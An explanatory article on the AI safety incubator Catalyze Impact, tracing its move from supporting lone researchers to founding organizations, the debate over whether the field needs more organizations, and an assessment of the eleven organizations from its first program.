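# Catalyze Impact and the case for independent researchers founding AI safety organizations

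## How Catalyze Impact moved from supporting lone researchers to starting organizations

Catalyze Impact is a non-profit incubator that helps people start AI safety organizations, which work to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. It introduces possible co-founders to one another, gives them advice and contacts, and helps them find their first funding. Alexandra Bos started Catalyze in the spring of 2023 while living in Amsterdam, and it ran its first incubation program from November 2024 to February 2025. Its early plans centered on alignment research, the technical side of AI safety, which studies how to build AI systems that do what people intend and how to check that they do.

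Bos first planned to help individuals who do this research alone. By the end of 2023, Catalyze wanted to help people found research organizations instead.

### Working alone on a grant

Independent AI safety researchers work without an employer, usually on a temporary personal grant. For years the best-known source of such grants was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which used donations to fund work on risks to humanity's long-term future. Anyone could apply at any time of year. One of its managers explained in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* that a typical stipend was about $100,000 for a year of work, while many recipients could have earned $200,000 to $500,000 or more as software engineers. Larger funders mostly did not offer such stipends, because their smallest grants were hundreds of thousands of dollars.

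In the payout report *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted 327 LTFF grants between January 2022 and April 2023, worth $12.16 million. The average grant was about $37,000, which would cover very roughly four to five months of one person's time at the typical stipend, though not every grant was a stipend. The fund approved 37% of all applications, and half of those it didn't quickly reject. EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organization, announced in 2026 that the fund was closing, after more than 820 grants since 2017.

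Many applicants came straight from training programs. The largest source was probably MATS (called SERI MATS in its early years), which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. According to the same LTFF manager, more than two-thirds of a typical MATS cohort applied to the fund. A grant let them do useful research and build a track record while they looked for a job.

In its first public post, in spring 2023, Catalyze Impact estimated that only 100 to 300 people worldwide were doing AI safety research and blamed a shortage of jobs. AI safety organizations found it hard to grow, so they hired few people, however good the applicants were. Someone who had just finished a training program and couldn't get one of these jobs could do research or a PhD in another field, take a job in capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer), or try to go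 independent.

Bos wrote that such people were "largely unable to secure research positions". When a commenter asked for the numbers, MATS was still collecting them. In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, and 72 people, a little under half, responded. Of these, 49% said they were working or interning on alignment or on the related problem of controlling AI systems, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. "Largely unable" therefore looks too strong, at least for MATS alumni a year later, although the 49% includes interns, and people who had left the field had less reason to respond. Still, 29% working independently is a lot for a program meant to lead into research careers. Some people also seem to move from one fellowship to the next. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of over 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, found that more than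 10% went on to another fellowship.

Some grant-funded researchers disliked the arrangement. One MATS alumnus described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another found short-term grants too stressful to continue.

### The plan of spring 2023

Bos wanted to remove these hardships. Catalyze Impact's *Co-found an incubator for independent AI Safety researchers* laid out the plan and advertised for a co-founder to join Bos, with applications closing on 8 June 2023. The post appeared on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers publish and debate.

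Bos argued that independent research demanded many qualities that have nothing to do with research. A person had to be good at raising money, at making contacts and at self-management, and had to accept a large career risk. Catalyze would supply some of this from outside, so that good researchers who lacked those qualities could work alone too. It planned four services:

- help with raising money, for promising people who did not yet have a grant;
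- peer support networks and introductions to mentors, against isolation and for feedback;
- coaching and accountability, to give the working week some structure;
- fiscal sponsorship.

In fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives and administers money for a person or group without a legal entity. Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, a page by an organization that sells this service, gives the reason for it: some grantmakers pay only organizations with the US tax status of a public charity, and setting one up is slow and expensive. In Catalyze's version, the researcher would nominally become an employee of Catalyze, which would receive the grant and handle the paperwork. The researcher would also have an institution to put on a CV. A commenter who did independent alignment research asked what obligations came with being an "employee", and Bos answered that none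 would affect the research.

Bos hoped the support would help independent researchers start sooner and get more done, as well as make them more comfortable. She also hoped that more research directions would be tried and that established organizations would later have better applicants. She considered whether independent work might become so attractive that people stopped applying to research organizations or founding them, but she thought this unlikely and promised to watch for it.

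Bos was a recent graduate in governance, economics and development, with little technical background. She had led a student team of 16 that organized TEDx events in Leiden, and had reached the last round of selection, roughly the top 3% of applicants, at Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that trains people to start charities and helps them find co-founders.

Commenters were friendly but asked what was new. One listed six existing bodies whose work seemed to overlap with the plan, among them MATS, the LTFF and Nonlinear, another organization that called itself an incubator. Bos replied that Catalyze would serve people who had already finished a program like MATS, and that it would not duplicate the LTFF because it would support researchers with grants and not pay them itself. The commenter responded that Nonlinear already let people apply to more than 45 AI safety funders with one form,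 and offered mental health and productivity grants to independent researchers as well as founders. Bos conceded this and suggested that Catalyze could connect its researchers with those services. She agreed that the services were not new and said the value lay mostly in packaging them for one group of people.

Two LessWrong readers raised more serious doubts. One asked how Catalyze could ease the shortage of mentors, which many people saw as one of the field's main bottlenecks, since introductions do not create mentors. The other said that much promising research seemed to need access to the most advanced AI models, which a person working alone would struggle to get. A third reader disagreed, saying there were more open questions about small, older models such as GPT-2 than one person had time to answer.

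People also disagreed about whether the field needed more research directions. The commenter who had pointed out the overlap objected to more idiosyncratic theories, but added that independent researchers could work within someone else's framework. None of the four services would have created jobs, so if the underlying problem was a shortage of jobs, the plan would only have helped people cope with it.

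### From lone researchers to new organizations

By late 2023 Catalyze Impact had a new plan, which it explained in an announcement on LessWrong and a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where people post projects and donors fund them in public. In the proposal, Catalyze again started from the shortage of research positions and noted that existing organizations were not growing fast enough, often because growth is hard and not always good for the organization. But it had become less positive about independent research, which it had presented in the spring as a lucky way around the shortage. It now described independent research as something talented people "resort to", and added that it didn't suit experienced people from other fields who had a mortgage and a family.

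Catalyze Impact's remedy was to create more employers. It announced on LessWrong that it saw the small number of AI safety organizations as a bottleneck and would pilot an incubation program similar to Charity Entrepreneurship's. Some participants would bring a research agenda, meaning a set of connected research questions and a plan for answering them that can occupy several people. Others would bring experience running things. Catalyze would do co-founder matching, which meant introducing participants to one another and having them work together before they committed to founding an organization. It would also introduce them to potential sources of seed funding, the first money an organization raises, whether as donations or investment. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the safety organization Apollo Research, also argued publicly in 2023 for more AI safety organizations.

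Catalyze does not appear to have published an explanation of why it dropped the first plan. Neither the proposal nor the announcement mentions it. The closest thing is Bos's guide *Deciding What Project/Org to Start*, which describes the method she used to decide on founding Catalyze. Much of it is adapted from Charity Entrepreneurship's materials.

Bos began with a list of about 85 ideas. She scored them in a weighted factor model, a table of scores on several criteria, with the more important criteria counting for more. Four people who knew her and the field checked the top 30. She then spent four to six hours researching each of the ten best ideas and another 15 to 20 hours on each of the last three, roughly 85 to 120 hours in total, before choosing one. The later version of the table had no detailed score for impact because Bos did not trust herself to score it accurately. She considered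 it in written reports and conversations with experts instead.

The guide fits the change of plan well. In the Manifund proposal, Catalyze wrote that it had chosen the incubator after "prioritizing between dozens" of ways to build up the field, and that Bos had spent the past months on this research. Bos also advises readers not to go for their first idea, since a broad search will probably turn up a better one. She does not connect this advice to the plan for lone researchers, and she published no scores, so it is unclear whether that plan scored slightly or far below the incubator, or whether it was on the list at all. The team also mentioned asking people who had started organizations, or wanted to, about their hurdles, and these conversations may have influenced the choice as much as the table did.

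At least one funder has since reached a similar conclusion. When EA Funds replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund in 2026, it wrote that "What's scarce is organizations" and that the field had far more infrastructure for training people than for starting new organizations. The new fund still takes applications from individuals.

### The first money and the moving start date

By then Kay Kozaronek and Gábor Szórád had joined Bos. Kozaronek was a MATS alumnus who had co-founded a small research group, Cadenza Labs, and Szórád had 15 years of experience running businesses, with teams of up to 8,200 people. The board of the Catalyze Impact Foundation had two members from outside the core team. Stan van Wingerden ran operations and finance at the young research organization Timaeus, and Magdalena Wache was an independent researcher.

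Catalyze's first sizable funding was $30,000 from Lightspeed Grants in August 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes a quick funding round with an application that should take one or two hours, funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Catalyze's expenses were low, and Bos estimated that $5,000 paid for one month of work. About $16,000 more came through Manifund. Despite reservations, Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS and an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, gave $15,000, enough for three months, so that Catalyze would not fail for lack of money while larger funders decided. Catalyze spent the Manifund money mainly on salaries.

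The pilot itself would cost far more. Catalyze budgeted $635,000 for a three-month program with 20 participants, including two months in London. Nearly half would go to participants' housing ($149,000) and stipends ($146,000), and another $139,000 would pay a Catalyze team of four for eight months. The stipend was only about $2,400 a month, so Catalyze was reluctant to make participants pay their own rent in London. Where possible, it wanted to raise money that would not otherwise have gone to AI safety.

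Catalyze proposed to run a shorter, smaller or more online version if it raised at least $260,000 but less than the full sum. In mid-2024 Bos reported that it had raised about $130,000, half that minimum, and would go ahead with an adjusted program. She did not say whether the total included the earlier grants. About 130 people had expressed interest in taking part. Meanwhile, the team had been advising founders of young safety organizations and introducing them to possible co-founders and funders.

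The start date moved with the money and the plan:

| When Catalyze gave the date | Planned start of the pilot |
|---|---|
| Spring 2023, in the plan for independent researchers | July 2023 |
| Later in 2023, with Lightspeed's funding secured | Fourth quarter of 2023 |
| Late 2023, in the Manifund proposal | First quarter of 2024 |
| In the LessWrong announcement | Second quarter of 2024 |
| Mid-2024, in the update to donors | Around August 2024 |
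| In the 2024 call for applications | November 2024 |

The last of these held. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open* gave a deadline of 8 September 2024, with an online phase in November and December and a London phase in January. Catalyze Impact calls this its Winter 2024/25 program. The program started in 2024. Catalyze itself started about a year and a half earlier, although people often describe it as a 2024 incubator.

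## The argument that a small organization serves researchers better than solo work

In September 2023, a few months after Bos proposed to help people work alone, Marius Hobbhahn made the opposite case in *There should be more AI safety orgs*. He called independent research a "band-aid" on a much bigger problem, which was that far more people could do useful AI safety work than existing organizations could employ. He wanted new organizations mainly because they would create full-time jobs. He said that having just started Apollo Research biased him.

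Hobbhahn and others who favor organizations argue that a salary gives researchers enough stability to leave another career. They also expect better accountability, because colleagues, managers, funders or customers notice when work stalls. An organization can also grow by hiring and training people, which someone on a personal grant usually can't do.

### How much talent was going unused

Hobbhahn's evidence came mostly from hiring. Apollo was hiring at the time, and he thought its applicants alone could have staffed a handful of new organizations. He had also seen people he considered employable fail to get into MATS, Anthropic, DeepMind or Redwood Research.

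Hobbhahn's best guess was that capable people outnumbered jobs by 2 to 20 times. The lower figure roughly counts people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of being hired, while the higher one includes those who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. He said he had no solid method, and he kept the numbers behind the guess private. Adding up rejections also exaggerates a surplus, since the same person may apply to several organizations. If the guess is roughly right, though, most of the unused talent needed training before they could contribute meaningfully.

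Hobbhahn agreed that joining an existing organization is normally wiser than founding one, but he didn't think the existing ones could grow fast enough. One commenter had once preferred expanding existing organizations, but changed their mind after talking to people who worked at them. Larger organizations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one project's bad reputation can damage the others.

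### Would a new organization be more stable?

In Hobbhahn's experience, almost nobody with a family or an established career would risk independent research. Women seemed to avoid it more than men, although he had only anecdotes for this. He believed that many people at technology companies would take a job in AI safety but not a personal grant. Two readers with jobs in related fields replied that they would gladly move into AI safety but saw no way to do so.

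Another reader had led a machine learning team before spending a year and a half researching alignment alone. Many safety organizations had rejected this person, who was "sick of trying to work entirely on my own". According to a later edit, Hobbhahn's post led to a good position.

Solo work remained common. MATS reported that among scholars from one of its 2024 cohorts who had stayed on for an extension, 33% were doing independent research by December 2024, 6% worked at technical safety organizations and 17% had not found a job.

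But a new organization isn't very stable either. Hobbhahn wanted funders to offer starter grants of $100,000 to $300,000 per person to groups of up to five, covering salaries, computing, food and an office for about a year. Elsewhere in the post he suggested $250,000 to $500,000 for five people for six months. Either way, the money would last about as long as a typical personal grant. He also recommended that groups of two to five start with a half-year trial and disband if it didn't work.

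Founding a small organization would give someone with a mortgage colleagues, but not much security. Security would come later, if the organization kept raising money. The cautious professionals Hobbhahn describes therefore seem more likely to join as early employees than to become founders, since he described many people as "lurking" until somebody else took the first step.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field. At least three had taken the risk of leaving stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. The interviewees were probably more determined than most, since the interviewers had looked for people already making a serious effort to switch.

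### Who notices when the work stalls?

A person working alone can spend months on a bad idea before anyone objects, perhaps until a funder reviews the grant for renewal. A colleague might notice within a week. Hobbhahn wrote only that working in a team is more productive and more fun. Some of what MATS alumni said in 2024 fits this, as 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 46% said they would benefit from more connections to research collaborators. However, a shared office or the coaching in Catalyze's first plan might provide some of the same benefits.

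AE Studio, a consulting company that also works on alignment, argues in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* that for-profit companies encourage accountability and dedication because people have money at stake. It recommends that founders who can't tell whether they are making progress on alignment as a whole pick a smaller problem and use customers' opinions as feedback.

AE Studio acknowledges that this puts a layer between founders and their real goal. Customers may also reward methods that work on today's AI systems but fail on more capable ones. The company considers this a serious worry, but not a reason to stop founding startups. It has an interest in that conclusion, since the same post recruits consultants and invites investors to get in touch. Customers can judge whether a tool saves them time or catches errors, but they are much less able to judge whether it makes a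 catastrophe less likely, so they hold a company to account mainly for its product.

People also disagree about whether researchers do better work in teams. The post *Consider giving money to people, not projects* encouraged donors to support talented individuals directly. In the comments, one person cited a common belief in the alignment field that most people do worse research when they are independent. Another disagreed, saying that most of the best work seemed to come from independent researchers and very small organizations, such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which then had teams of three or four.

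The second commenter conceded that many independent researchers never make progress and that organizations get more reliable output from the people they hire. But the commenter thought much of that output was harmful, because people who get stuck on hard research problems end up doing ordinary machine learning engineering.

These positions are compatible, because the average researcher may do better in an organization even if a few people outside the large ones produce most of the best work. Neither commenter compared research output, and a fair comparison would be difficult, since people who choose to work alone may differ from those who don't. The two examples are also organizations, so they support staying small more than working alone.

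A third commenter suggested that if one particular person can do the work and would be hard to replace, it is cheaper to fund that person directly, without accounts, an office or a legal entity. In the commenter's view, the work needs an organization if it should continue after that person leaves.

### How fast would the field have to grow?

Ryan Kidd, the MATS co-director who had helped fund Catalyze, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that a good founder has a multiplier effect by recruiting, training and placing other people. Yet the field, he wrote, gives researchers more status, higher pay and better access to offices and advisers than founders, so people who could found organizations either do research or leave. He also thought that people who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be cautious and theoretical, which founders usually are not. He recommended more publicity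 for founders, funding calls aimed at new organizations, and more prominence for incubators, including Catalyze.

Kidd described the post as "hot takes", written with ChatGPT and with less support than he would have liked, and noted his conflict of interest as a founder. In a reply, he added that about 10% of MATS alumni had founded something, although he had done little more than give a short talk in each program and invite interested people to chat. He took this as a sign that founders come forward once they know it's an option. In April 2026, AISafety.com published a page for founders, largely at Kidd's suggestion. The announcement, *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, described the field as "at least partly bottlenecked by a lack of orgs". MATS added a track for founders and field-builders that autumn.

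Kidd considered what it would take for the field to grow 10 to 100 times in eight years. Hobbhahn had wanted even faster growth. He compared the 100 to 500 people then working full-time on alignment with the 130,000 on the Manhattan Project and the 400,000 on the Apollo program, and concluded that the field might have to grow about a thousandfold. That meant growing tenfold every five years for 15 years, but he expected to have less time and wanted most of the growth early, so he proposed tenfold every two years. He admitted that the comparison was loose, and nobody knows whether alignment research could use that many people.

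To grow by a factor F in T years, a field must multiply its size by F^(1/T) each year. The table compares the two writers' targets with the growth they or others reported:

| Target or reported growth | Growth per year | Growth over eight years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn: tenfold in two years | 3.2x | 10,000x |
| Kidd: hundredfold in eight years | 1.78x | 100x |
| Hobbhahn's slower case: tenfold in five years | 1.58x | 40x |
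| Kidd: tenfold in eight years | 1.33x | 10x |
| Research talent deployed by MATS, according to Kidd | 1.25x | 6x |

Hobbhahn thought a handful of existing organizations could manage tenfold growth every four years, and that only faster growth would probably require new ones. Tenfold growth in four years is 1.78x a year, the same as Kidd's most ambitious target. By Hobbhahn's estimate, Kidd's target would not necessarily require new organizations.

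In practice, the field has grown much more slowly. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese counted 67 active technical AI safety organizations with 604 staff, and about 500 more people in governance, policy and advocacy. He estimated that the number of technical staff had grown by 21% a year since 2010, and the number of technical organizations by 24%. At 21% a year, technical staff would grow less than fivefold in eight years.

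McAleese found the organizations with the help of an AI search tool and estimated staff numbers from their websites. A researcher at one of the listed centers objected that the count left out many academics and Chinese groups and was too low for the researcher's own center. The data also contain only one staff figure per organization, so they can't show how fast the older ones grew.

New organizations can clearly create jobs, but most of the recent technical ones created very few. Thirty of the technical groups date from 2023 or later, and together they had 243 staff, about 40% of the technical total. Half of the thirty had three people or fewer. More than half of the 243 staff worked at METR, Goodfire, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, which is a government body.

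### Would more people speed up the research?

Some alignment researchers doubt that founding more organizations would produce answers sooner. They think people capable of leading research nearly always start a new line of work instead of advancing someone else's. Assistants and good administration might double a leader's speed, but having ten leaders pursue separate lines of work doesn't finish any of them sooner. If each line takes 30 years, the first answer still takes 30 years.

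Others reply that the paths differ in length and many lead nowhere, so trying more of them improves the odds of finding a short one that works. That seems right, although trying more paths doesn't shorten any of them. The doubt is also a better argument against building one large team than against giving each leader two or three colleagues.

A related objection is that the field lacks research agendas, not organizations. Hobbhahn replied in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that a new group can spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work, or taking on projects other organizations want to hand over. He thought many people he knew could run an agenda for three to ten people, even though they had never led research. He named two promising agendas from fairly junior researchers that he would have funded with at least $500,000 for a year. The organizations associated with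 them, Timaeus and Cadenza Labs, had eight and three staff in McAleese's count. Both fall within Hobbhahn's range of three to ten, though he had picked these agendas because they looked promising.

When others said the real shortage was mentors, Hobbhahn answered that people learn to mentor by doing it. Many newcomers had managed people elsewhere, and many capable mentors worked at large AI companies where they took on few beginners. Before he started Apollo, he had also worried about finding operations staff, but he no longer did.

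The later evidence is less encouraging. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, found plenty of junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. Operations jobs, especially senior ones, were among the hardest to fill. The review found anecdotes of a founder shortage but no systematic data. A new organization run by beginners might eventually produce mentors, but until then it adds to the demand for them.

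### When is founding worth more than working alone?

A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a year of solo research is worth 1. A founder spends half the year on management and raising money, and so does research worth 0.5 whether the organization succeeds or not. It succeeds with probability p, in which case it employs n other people for the year. Each of them adds c, the value of their work there minus the value of what they would have done otherwise. The expected value of founding is then:

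0.5 + p × n × c

With a 30% chance of success and four employees, this comes to 0.5 + 1.2c, so founding beats solo work if c is above about 0.42. If the employees would otherwise have done almost nothing for AI safety (c = 0.9), founding is worth 1.58. If they would have found similar jobs in the field anyway (c = 0.1), it is worth only 0.62. The chance of success matters less. Founding is still better than solo work in the first case if the chance is halved, and still worse in the second if it is doubled. A much larger organization could make up for a low c, but few new ones have grown large.

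Hobbhahn wrote that the field would lose little by funding new organizations even if more than half of them failed, because many of the people involved couldn't otherwise contribute and some might go into capabilities research instead. Employees of a failed organization could take their new skills to another.

The calculation changes if the funder has little money. In the same example, founding pays for an average of 2.2 people (the founder and 1.2 employees) but produces at most 1.7 years' worth of solo research, even if c is 1. If everyone costs the same and there are enough good solo applicants, supporting them is a better use of the money. Founding is better only if people do better research in a team, or if the good people left to fund won't work alone. In the comments on Hobbhahn's post, an LTFF manager guessed that, even with about twice as much money, the fund would probably support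 more independent researchers before it supported most new organizations.

### Is the talent still unused?

The figures for MATS alumni suggest a lower c than Hobbhahn assumed. He hoped that at least half of MATS participants would one day be hired straight after the program, and thought the field was nowhere near that. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that 80% of alumni were working in AI safety. MATS gives the same figure for people who finished before 2025. If most of a new organization's recruits would have found safety work anyway, the organization mainly changes where they do that work.

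However, the 80% working in the field may include people who were working independently rather than hired. The similar total in the 2024 alumni survey, 78%, included the 29% who were working independently. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also warns that MATS is prestigious and may place its participants better than most fellowships do.

More importantly, MATS alumni are a small, carefully chosen group. For summer 2026, MATS made offers to about 120 of its about 2,200 applicants. The unused talent Hobbhahn described included people whom such programs reject, and the 80% figure excludes them.

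The field as a whole still seems to have more trained people than jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's estimate of how many people worked in AI safety in 2025. The comparison is rough because some people do more than one fellowship and McAleese probably missed many jobs.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* gives mixed accounts from employers. One organization received 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified right away. Yet posts stayed open for months, and another organization found that people with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials.

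Founders can recruit experienced researchers and MATS alumni, who can start quickly, but many of them would be working in AI safety anyway. The people with the fewest other ways into the field would add more by joining, but they are also the most likely to need a mentor.

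## What Catalyze's first program did and what its record shows

Some founders in Catalyze's pilot had finished MATS and already worked on AI safety, while others had spent years in fields such as digital risk management. Over 200 people applied, according to a later job advertisement by Catalyze Impact (2025), and eleven organizations came out of the program. Catalyze did not say how many people it admitted, but it later named 16 founders, about 8% of 200 applicants.

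### How the program worked

Catalyze Impact invited applications from researchers or engineers who knew AI safety well, generalists with experience in areas such as finance, hiring or founding organizations, and all-rounders with some of both. Applicants needed a preliminary plan for a research organization or had to be willing to join someone who had one. In its 2023 proposal, Catalyze had intended to screen plans itself first, then show those it selected to a panel of experts with differing opinions. It wanted plans with a clear path to impact that could grow into something larger.

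The first phase ran online in November and December 2024. Participants did joint projects to find out whether they worked well together, and developed their plans. Towards the end, they decided whether to continue with their co-founder, and Catalyze assessed whether each team suited the second phase.

That phase took place in London in January, at the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared workspace for AI safety. Founders started building their organizations and prepared to raise money. They could consult mentors and advisers during office hours and request a stipend.

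Catalyze originally wanted one month online and two in London. With less money than it had hoped for, it ran roughly two months online and one in London. It had warned in the proposal that more time online would make it harder to judge co-founders and make contacts in the field.

Catalyze Impact set up two networks of funders to provide the first donations and investments. The Seed Funding Circle was for people and organizations able to donate at least $15,000 a year to non-profits. The Investor Network was for those able to invest at least $20,000 a year in companies. Members did not have to commit any money. Catalyze expected to hold about two rounds a year, each taking a member 2 to 10 hours. In a non-profit round, members would consider three to six proposals and either choose themselves or let independent experts choose for them.

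Catalyze thought that $50,000 to $300,000 could start a new organization. Reaching even the lower figure would take four donors giving the minimum, so the circle depended on a few larger donors. The first round and the first pitch event for investors were due in early February 2025, as the program ended.

### Seven of the eleven had one founder

After the program, Catalyze Impact introduced the eleven organizations and gave the amount of money each was looking for:

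| Organization | Field | Founders named | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Modeling threats from AI agents and testing safeguards | 2 | $400,000 |
| Unnamed company of Jacques Thibodeau | Automating AI safety research | 1 | $400,000 |
| TamperSec | Protecting AI hardware from tampering | 1 | Up to $2 million |
| Netholabs | Emulating whole brains | 3 | Investment, no figure |
| More Light | Protecting insiders who speak up about AI companies | 1 | About $700,000 |
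| Lyra Research (Ronak Mehta) | Automating AI safety research | 1 | $100,000 |
| Luthien | Practical tools for controlling AI systems that misbehave | 1 | $500,000 |
| Live Theory | New research methods that rely on AI | 1 | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Testing AI agents that run for days or weeks | 1 | $50,000 to $200,000 |
| Aintelope | Safety mechanisms modeled on biology | 2 | 475,000 (no currency given) |
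| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for employees of leading AI companies | 2 | $264,000 for six months |

Eight of them were non-profits or expected to become non-profits. Catalyze had advertised the program for technical research organizations, but More Light and the AI Leadership Collective did other kinds of work. The AI Leadership Collective changed direction, and within a few months one of its founders, Cecilia Callas, was describing an AI safety communications project that had seed funding.

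Seven of the eleven named only one founder, so the program had not yet produced a founding team for most of them, even though it spent its whole first phase on co-founder matching. Some people tried partnerships that didn't work out. Mehta, for example, started working with another participant, but they separated towards the end of January. A failed trial can still be useful, since a bad match does much less harm if it is discovered before founding an organization than afterwards.

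Not all eleven organizations began with Catalyze. TamperSec's founder had worked on it full-time since September 2024, two months before the program started, with support from three other programs and funders. Netholabs was already planning its third animal research facility, and Live Theory had about four people giving it much of their time. Catalyze may have helped all three considerably, but its job advertisement says it "incubated 11 organizations", which covers both founding an organization and helping one that already existed.

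### Catalyze's own targets

The 2023 proposal on Manifund contained several indicators of success. Catalyze Impact later reported to its donors on the same page, but mostly gave other figures. The table sets the original targets against what the public can check:

| Target | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| At least 8 researchers and 8 entrepreneurs take part | Catalyze named 16 founders but did not divide them this way |
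| At least 30% of the organizations each raise over $1 million within a year | Very probably missed |
| Good research within two years, for example four papers at leading machine learning conferences | The two years end in February 2027 |
| At least three in five participants still work with a co-founder from the program four months after it ends | No figure, though a rough estimate is possible |
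| More than 80% of graduates would recommend the program | No figure |
| Participants meet an average of 20 people in AI safety whom they could ask for a favor | No figure |

To meet the $1 million target, four of the eleven organizations would have had to raise that much each. Only TamperSec openly sought $1 million or more, and Netholabs gave no figure. The other nine asked for $700,000 or less, so at least two of them would have had to raise more than they had asked for.

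The co-founder target is a closer call. Nine of the 16 named founders, or 56%, appeared alongside a co-founder. Mehta and Thibodeau then teamed up and were still together four months after the program, which brings the share to 11 of 16, or 69%. But some of the other teams may have formed before the program, and the 16 exclude any participants who founded nothing. If 20 people took part, for example, 11 would be 55%, just below the target.

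Donors would learn little from the research target even if all the figures were available, because a company that protects hardware or an organization that protects insiders could do well without presenting a paper at a machine learning conference.

Catalyze set these targets for a larger and better-funded program than the one it ran, so missing some of them is not surprising. It had also estimated a medium to high chance that a significant portion of its organizations would fail to have a big impact, and named poor co-founder fit, disappointing research plans and lack of money as likely causes.

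### Three organizations that Catalyze chose as examples

In its report to donors, Catalyze highlighted Luthien, Wiser Human and Coordinal Research, which Mehta and Thibodeau formed together. Members of Catalyze's Seed Funding Circle had given or promised the three organizations about $315,000 in total. The organizations had asked for $1.4 million, counting both Mehta's and Thibodeau's original requests.

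| Organization | Money sought | Raised through the circle, according to Catalyze | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luthien | $500,000 | Nearly $190,000 | 38% |
| Coordinal Research | $500,000 | $110,000 | 22% |
| Wiser Human | $400,000 | $15,000 | 4% |

Jai Dhyani, a former Meta and Amazon engineer and a MATS alumnus, founded Luthien in January 2025. On its Manifund funding page, *Luthien*, he reported raising about $187,000. About 80% of this came from a one-time grant of $150,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and individuals gave the rest.

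Dhyani at first thought another $5,000 in donations would be a good enough sign to hire a second full-time person. In May 2025, after budgeting for the coming year, Dhyani raised that threshold to $100,000. According to the Luthien website, Scott Wofford became a co-founder in March 2025, shortly after the program.

A later version of Dhyani's funding page adds $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and *Jai Dhyani*, the founder's Manifund profile, records a further $125,000 donation in late 2025. By then Luthien had raised more than $300,000, over three-fifths of its goal.

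In early 2026, Luthien became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It did so partly to join Seldon Lab, a San Francisco accelerator that accepted only for-profit companies. Luthien (2026) also complained that grants came too slowly for a fast-changing market, and that the US tax authorities still hadn't decided whether donations to it were tax-deductible.

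By summer Dhyani had moved on to a new research group, Separatrix, which studies how to make cooperation between people and AI systems more likely. In its funding proposal, *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs*, Dhyani called Luthien a "previous project" and referred readers to its post-mortem. Separatrix began with about $30,000 left over from Luthien and has since received about $205,000 through Manifund, more than Luthien raised in its first months. Luthien did not last, at least as Dhyani's project, but Dhyani kept working on AI safety and raising money for it. Dhyani also says the experience at Luthien motivated much of the new research.

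**Coordinal Research.** Mehta had finished MATS and left a machine learning job before the program began. Thibodeau had been an independent researcher, so Coordinal replaced his solo work, the kind of work that Hobbhahn and Catalyze considered a poor substitute for a job.

Catalyze's part in Coordinal Research's fundraising looks less direct in Mehta's 2026 account of the organization's end than in the report to donors. Catalyze arranged the first meeting with a funder, but Mehta and Thibodeau each pitched to the funder during the program and were declined both times. In April 2025, someone from a co-working space put Mehta back in touch with the funder. Mehta spent about three hours writing a better pitch in a single email, and the funder agreed. With some support from others, Coordinal secured a $125,000 investment.

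The partnership ended in October 2025. Mehta started again with a new co-founder in November, but they separated in late January 2026. Mehta then asked Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, for $1 million to run a small team for a year. It declined in April, citing too little research experience, and Mehta wound down the work. Mehta and Thibodeau would have counted towards Catalyze's co-founder target because they stayed together well beyond four months, but they had separated before the end of the year.

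**Wiser Human.** Francesca Gomez and Sebastien Ben M'Barek had both worked in digital risk management. They are closer than Dhyani, Mehta or Thibodeau to the experienced outsiders Hobbhahn hoped new organizations would attract, but they received the least money, $15,000. That is the smallest amount a single member of the circle should be able to give in a year. Gomez later said the program had produced materials for larger grant applications, but she didn't say whether those applications succeeded.

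Two of the three examples had therefore stopped or lost their founder within about a year and a half. That is disappointing because Catalyze had presented all three as promising, though Hobbhahn had allowed that more than half of new organizations might fail. The remaining organizations may have fared differently, for better or worse, especially TamperSec and Netholabs, which were looking for investors.

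### What the participants' ratings can show

Catalyze's most favorable figures come from its participants. They estimated that the program had sped up the founding of their organizations by about 11 months on average. At the end of the online phase, 66% said their time in it had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and 85% said the same at the end of the London phase.

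The ratings are good evidence that most participants did not think Catalyze had wasted their time. This is relevant to a risk listed in the 2023 proposal, that the program would take talented people away from better work. Participants know their own alternatives best, and someone who had planned to spend the winter applying for jobs can probably tell whether three months of work on an organization was a better use of the time.

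The rise from 66% to 85% is harder to interpret. Meeting in person may have been more useful, as Catalyze had predicted, but the rise could also reflect who stayed. Participants and Catalyze both decided who would continue to London, and people who disliked the online phase were presumably more likely to leave. Suppose 100 people had started and 66 gave the high rating. If 22 of the other 34 then left, the share giving the high rating would rise to 85% (66 of 78) even if nobody changed their mind. Catalyze did not publish how many people answered or how many left between the phases, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from people leaving.

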